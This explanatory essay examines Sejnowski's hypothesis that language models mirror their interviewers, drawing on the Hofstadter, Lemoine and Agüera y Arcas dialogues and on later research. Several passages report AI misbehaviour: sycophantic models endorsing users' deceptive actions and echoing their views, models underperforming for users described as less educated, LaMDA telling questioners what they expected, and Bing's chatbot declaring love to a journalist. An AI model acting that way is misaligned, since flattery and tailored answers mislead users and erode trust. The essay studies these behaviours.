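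Hofstadter was afraid well before he changed his mind. In 2014, at a meeting Agüera y Arcas organised at Google, he told a group of AI engineers that he was terrified. Mitchell, who was there, later explained that Hofstadter dreaded finding out that intelligence and creativity were easy to produce.

David Brooks interviewed Hofstadter for a *New York Times* column published on July 13, 2023. Hofstadter told him that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could". He has long held that intelligence means finding the essence of a situation, usually by analogy. For example, if a columnist hears that you haven't read his column and replies that he never wanted you to, you think of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time. He asked how anyone could then deny that it was thinking. He also believes that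 consciousness comes in degrees, from a bee to a dog to an adult human, and that wherever there is thinking there is some consciousness. He said people were approaching the point where "we're going to have to grant it some degree of consciousness".

Hofstadter took a very different tone in a later letter, a reply to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published it in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, and it was online by November 2025. Hofstadter writes that he has received dozens of similar emails, full of excited passages by language models about recursion and awakening, which read to him like reworked science fiction about conscious robots. "The glibness is the giveaway", he writes, and he finds nothing in the reader's material that resembles genuine thinking. He says that being an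 "I" involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death.

The letter and the 2023 remarks are partly compatible. In 2023 Hofstadter was judging what models could do with analogies, and in the letter he was judging what they wrote about themselves. A model could handle analogies well even if its claims to be conscious were worthless as evidence. Questions about machine consciousness are slow pitches in the terms of his 2022 essay, meaning they are easy for a model to answer, because the training text contains thousands of stories about conscious robots. He also allows for degrees of consciousness, so a system might have a little without being an "I" in the letter's sense.

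Even so, Hofstadter's emphasis has changed. In 2023 good performance made him wonder how anyone could deny that a machine was thinking. In the letter he treats fluent performance as misleading and demands a life in the physical world, which no chatbot has had. He doesn't mention or withdraw his earlier remarks, and he doesn't rule out conscious machines. He attached a piece based on a passage in his 1997 book *Le Ton beau de Marot*, about a computer system called AMT, to show what he would accept as evidence of genuine thinking.

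Better prompting does not seem to be why Hofstadter changed his mind in 2023. He and Brooks both point to what newer systems could do, and neither suggests that Hofstadter had been asking the wrong questions. But the difference between a better model and a better prompt is not sharp. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so users no longer had to set up the exchange themselves, as Sejnowski did when he told GPT-3 what sort of bot it was.

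Prompting probably mattered more to the passages that Hofstadter rejected in the letter. They came from models talking with people, or with each other, about whether machines were becoming conscious. He warns his correspondent about the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. It is the tendency to see understanding in a machine that uses humanlike language. The effect explains why someone might believe such passages, but the person's prompts may help explain why the model wrote them.

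## The claim that models mirror their users

Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis holds that a model's apparent intelligence reflects its questioner's. This goes beyond the idea that prompts shape a model's answers, because it is a claim about the people who write the prompts. In the ordinary Turing test, a human judge questions unseen partners and tries to tell the machine from the person. In Sejnowski's Reverse Turing Test, the model's answers reveal something about the human. *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* argues that, if he is right, these interviews may teach us more about the interviewers than about the models.

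### From prompts to people

The lecture slides for Sejnowski's *Brains and AI* argue that language models "mirror the intelligence of the interviewer" because ChatGPT gave a sophisticated answer to a sophisticated question and a nonsensical answer to a nonsensical one. But this evidence is about the questions, which may not reflect the interviewer's intelligence. An intelligent person can ask a silly question on purpose, and anyone can paste in a clever question that someone else wrote.

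Sejnowski explains the mirroring in terms of personas. He told a local business newspaper in March 2023 that a model learns from the writing of many people and has to adopt one of their personas to respond (Kastner, *La Jolla Scientist Calls Chatbot Behavior 'Terra Incognita'*). A scientific question calls for a scientist's persona, and a request for a Hemingway-style story calls for Hemingway's. Sejnowski says in the Salk Institute's press release that when he talks to ChatGPT, it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back.

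Mirroring is plausible for a system trained to predict text, since a neuroscientist's question is often followed by another neuroscientist's answer. But the Hemingway example doesn't involve mirroring, because a user can ask for Hemingway without writing like him. The prompt selects a persona, which may or may not resemble the user's.

The person talking to a model may not have written the most important part of the prompt. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), participants were no better than chance at telling three AI systems from humans when the systems were "suitably prompted". The researchers had supplied those prompts, so the participants were partly responding to the researchers' work.

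Sejnowski also applies the comparison to more than intelligence. The Salk Institute's release describes chatbots as taking on their interviewers' opinions and so strengthening their biases. He also compares chatbots to the Mirror of Erised in the first Harry Potter book, which shows people their deepest desire but gives them "neither knowledge nor truth". ("Erised" is "desire" backwards.)

Mirroring a user's intelligence, beliefs or wishes can lead to different responses. Suppose a brilliant physicist believes that a chatbot is conscious but hopes that it isn't. A model that mirrored her intelligence would discuss the question well, one that mirrored her beliefs would say it was conscious, and one that mirrored her wishes would say it wasn't.

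### Lemoine's leading question

Blake Lemoine's interview with LaMDA is the best example of a model mirroring a user's beliefs. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied "Absolutely" and said it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. The question took LaMDA's sentience for granted, so even a "no" would not have denied it. In another answer, LaMDA said it was aware of its existence and felt happy or sad at times.

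Lemoine and a collaborator put together the published transcript from several sessions. They edited some of their own questions for readability, but not LaMDA's answers. This matters for the mirror hypothesis because readers can't always see the exact words LaMDA was answering.

Nitasha Tiku, who reported Lemoine's story for *The Washington Post* in June 2022, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and described itself as a dialogue agent, the opposite of what it had told Lemoine. Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. This explanation is very close to Sejnowski's view, but it weakens Lemoine's own case. If LaMDA's answer depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, its claim to be a person was poor evidence that it was one.

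### A clever questioner and foolish answers

Hofstadter's dialogue fits poorly with the hypothesis that models mirror their users' intelligence. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines, yet GPT-3 gave him foolish answers. Sejnowski's rerun is no better as evidence. His intelligence was the same throughout, but GPT-3 went from inventing facts to replying "Nonsense" when only the instruction changed.

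A defender could say that a model reflects the intelligence shown in the text, since it knows nothing else about the user. This is a reasonable revision, but it undermines the Reverse Turing Test, because the text can misrepresent the person who wrote it. GPT-3 accepted what Hofstadter's questions presupposed, though he believed none of it. Someone who knew him only from this transcript might conclude that he thought people had moved the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

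### The LaMDA side

Sejnowski reprinted Agüera y Arcas's playground dialogue with LaMDA but did not rerun it with other prompts, so his evidence that a prompt can turn a bad answer into a good one comes from GPT-3. He did not show that a different prompt would have led LaMDA to give foolish answers.

Agüera y Arcas's questions don't plainly lead LaMDA to its answers either. In the story, Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion with a quick glance at Ramesh, and Mateo squishes it in his fist. Agüera y Arcas first asks an open question about what might be going through Lucy's head, and LaMDA answers that she may feel slighted or think that Mateo is a bully. He then asks why Ramesh might be pleased if Ramesh had tried to play with Lucy earlier. This question reveals that Ramesh is pleased and hints at a motive, but LaMDA still has to connect the two. It suggests that Ramesh is pleased because Lucy is learning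 that Mateo may not always be a good playmate.

When Agüera y Arcas asks what is in Mateo's hand, LaMDA describes a crushed yellow flower. The story never mentions the colour. LaMDA got it from what it had learned about dandelions, so its answers included information that Agüera y Arcas had not supplied.

Agüera y Arcas writes that LaMDA told him what it believed Ramesh felt that Lucy had learned about what Mateo thought of her overture. LaMDA's sentence about Ramesh is simpler and doesn't mention what Mateo thought of the flower. Some of the "high order social modelling" he found is therefore in his own description of the answer. In this respect he may have been seeing his own intelligence, but he added it after LaMDA had replied, so his prompts can't explain this.

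### Did each man get what he wanted?

The comparison with the Mirror of Erised can't fail if we infer what people wanted from what they found. Read that way, it seems to fit all three interviews. Lemoine wanted a person and found one, Agüera y Arcas hoped for understanding and found it, and Hofstadter, who had long dreaded learning that intelligence was easy to produce, found none. A real test would record their wishes beforehand. The hypothesis would also need to explain how the model could detect those wishes, since Hofstadter didn't tell GPT-3 in his questions that he hoped for bad answers.

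Sejnowski's slides add a fourth conversation that is harder to reconcile with the mirroring claim. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, talked to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot asked if he liked it, and Roose replied that he trusted and liked it. It then told him that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose's friendly answer may have encouraged this, and the Salk Institute's release makes the general point that emotional prompts get emotional replies. But although the chatbot matched the emotional tone of the conversation, it went much further than Roose, who had not declared love. According to Kastner, who mistakenly calls the chatbot ChatGPT, it also pressed him about his relationship with his wife.

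### Gelman's request

Besides having different interviewers, the three interviews used different questions and involved two systems with different training. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, had run into this problem in February 2022, four months before the *Economist* essays. Agüera y Arcas had published impressive conversations with LaMDA in his longer essay, while Gary Smith, an economist sceptical of AI, had published poor ones with GPT-3. Gelman wondered whether Agüera y Arcas had picked questions that LaMDA could handle, whether Smith had looked for questions that GPT-3 would answer badly, or whether LaMDA was simply better.

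In *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help*, Gelman asked someone at Google to give LaMDA twelve inputs, eight from Agüera y Arcas and four from Smith. Each input was to start a new conversation and be run three times, because the answers vary by chance. He wanted all 36 responses, with the default settings and no special tuning. Smith tried Agüera y Arcas's inputs on GPT-3 and got answers that Gelman called "amusingly unimpressive". Gelman had contacted Agüera y Arcas twice and got no reply, so he had no LaMDA answers to compare with GPT-3's.

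Smith's half of the comparison suggests that the questions alone did not produce LaMDA's good answers. It can't show how much of the difference came from the system rather than the prompt, because Smith used OpenAI's ready-made "Chat" example, which opened with a description of a helpful, clever and very friendly assistant.

To test Sejnowski's explanation with Gelman's plan, the experimenter would also have to try several prompts on each system, not only the default. If a better prompt improved both systems' answers and closed most of the gap, that would support Sejnowski's explanation. If LaMDA did better with every prompt, that would suggest the difference came from the system. A Google employee noted in a comment on Gelman's post that LaMDA was a general language model with further training on dialogue. Testing the general model as well would have shown what the extra training contributed.

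A dialogue is also harder to compare than a single question. Gelman's input about Alice's glasses ends with "Are you with me so far?", before Bob moves the glasses, and the part that tests theory of mind comes several turns later. An experimenter would have to script those turns in advance so that a skilled interviewer could not help one system by rephrasing a question.

### Sejnowski's proposed test

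Sejnowski proposed a way to test the mirror hypothesis. Human raters would score the intelligence of the interviewer and of the model in each conversation. If the hypothesis is correct, the two scores should be strongly correlated.

The three interviews Sejnowski discusses can't supply this evidence. Even if the interviewers' scores were unrelated to their models' scores, the two rankings would match one time in six, assuming no ties. Sejnowski also chose these interviews because their conclusions were so different, and readers already know what each interviewer concluded. A natural way of scoring would also give Hofstadter a high score and GPT-3 a low one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

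A proper test would use many interviewers and several controls:

- Everyone would talk to the same version of one model, with the same settings and on the same assigned topics. Otherwise a conversation about physics might earn both sides a higher score than one about breakfast.
- Separate raters would score each side without seeing the other, because a brilliant answer can make an ordinary question look clever.
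- The interviewers would take an intelligence test beforehand. This would separate the claim about people from the weaker claim about prompts.
- Some of them would deliberately write foolish prompts, as Hofstadter did, or use prompts written by others.
- Human experts would answer some of the same prompts for comparison.

The last control matters because people also adjust to each other. A good physics teacher gives a colleague a more sophisticated answer than she gives a child, but that does not make her intelligence a reflection of theirs. A strong correlation would show that a model matches its user's level, but not that the model has no ability of its own. Matching someone's level may itself require ability.

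### Later evidence

A report from the AI company Anthropic (2026) comes close to Sejnowski's test. The company had its model Claude answer set questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025, some about the skills of the user and of Claude. The company found a "very high correlation between human and AI education", as quoted by Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology. The report suggests that how people prompt a model determines how effective it can be.

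Sejnowski predicted this pattern, but users chose their own tasks, and specialists tend to ask specialised questions. Claude also scored conversations in which it had taken part. Downes adds that people used AI more for tasks that called for more education, but that it succeeded less often on them. The education level of an answer is therefore a poor measure of its quality, since a model could match an expert's vocabulary and still fail at the expert's task.

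In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave three models the same factual questions with different short biographies of the user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The models tended to do worse when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. This is better evidence for a kind of mirroring, because differences in topic can't explain the result. But the models were responding to a description, so a well-educated user who claimed to have little schooling could get the same result.

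There is stronger evidence that models mirror their users' beliefs, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had models answer questions after reading a user's self-description that indicated the user's views. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, the answers of the largest models, with 52 billion weights, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Models that weren't trained on human preferences did this about as much as models that were. This fits Sejnowski's idea that the tendency comes from continuing a text in keeping with what came before.

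Models can also tell people what they want to hear about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated its responses as better. Training models on users' ratings may therefore reward flattery. If so, the comparison with the Mirror of Erised fits later chatbots better than the original GPT-3.

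Models differ, though, in how readily they go along with their users. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (Ding, Wei and Xu, 2023) includes a small test with a question much like Lemoine's. Asked about the nature of its consciousness, GPT-3.5 said it had none. When the question began "You have consciousness", it said it had "a form of simulated consciousness". GPT-4 denied being conscious both times. Ding, Wei and Xu suspect that GPT-3.5's training had made it more inclined to agree politely with the user. They tried very few questions, but the contrast suggests that only some models are swayed by a leading question.

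### How others took up the idea

The Salk Institute's release changed Sejnowski's claim in several ways. It credits him with Hofstadter's question about the Channel and says he tested LaMDA, although the LaMDA dialogues in his paper are Agüera y Arcas's and Lemoine's. It also says that in a Reverse Turing Test the chatbot "must determine how well the interviewer exhibits human intelligence". This makes the chatbot a judge, whereas in Sejnowski's version the human reveals something through the conversation and the model does not have to assess anyone.

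Kastner describes the idea as one of Sejnowski's "findings", but quotes him calling it "my hypothesis". Kastner also quotes Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist who once worked in Sejnowski's laboratory, as saying that people are failing "their own mirror test" because they don't recognise that they are chatting with themselves.

Some researchers have been just as generous to the hypothesis. Ding and colleagues write that it "is proved" by the very different answers that models give to the same questions after different prompts. Those answers show that prompts matter, but not that a model's intelligence rises and falls with its user's. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024), a study of how well chatbots imitate particular people, is more careful, citing Sejnowski only for the suggestion that reverse Turing tests can yield insights into human thinking.

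Sejnowski continued to use the interviews in his slides for *Brains and AI*, which include extracts from all three. He correctly attributes the Channel exchange to Hofstadter and Bender, and restates the mirror hypothesis without the test he had proposed for it. The slides also list his 2024 book on language models, *The Deep Language Revolution*.

The mirror has also become a popular image among writers who don't draw on Sejnowski. Khadangi's *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which doesn't cite him, takes the image from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that language models reflect humanity's accumulated writing. On this view, LaMDA could describe happiness and sadness no matter who was asking, because people have written about those feelings for centuries.

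Khadangi also proposes a "Reverse Mirror Test", in which researchers would change how a chatbot talks, for example by removing the word "I" or adding an autobiography, and see whether people's judgements about its consciousness changed. The underlying system would stay the same. Khadangi cites a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which people saw more consciousness in text that expressed the system's emotions or reflected on its thinking. The test sounds like Sejnowski's, but it measures what users read into a conversation, while his hypothesis is about what they put into it. Lemoine may have done both, since he asked LaMDA a question that assumed it was sentient and then took its answer as testimony.
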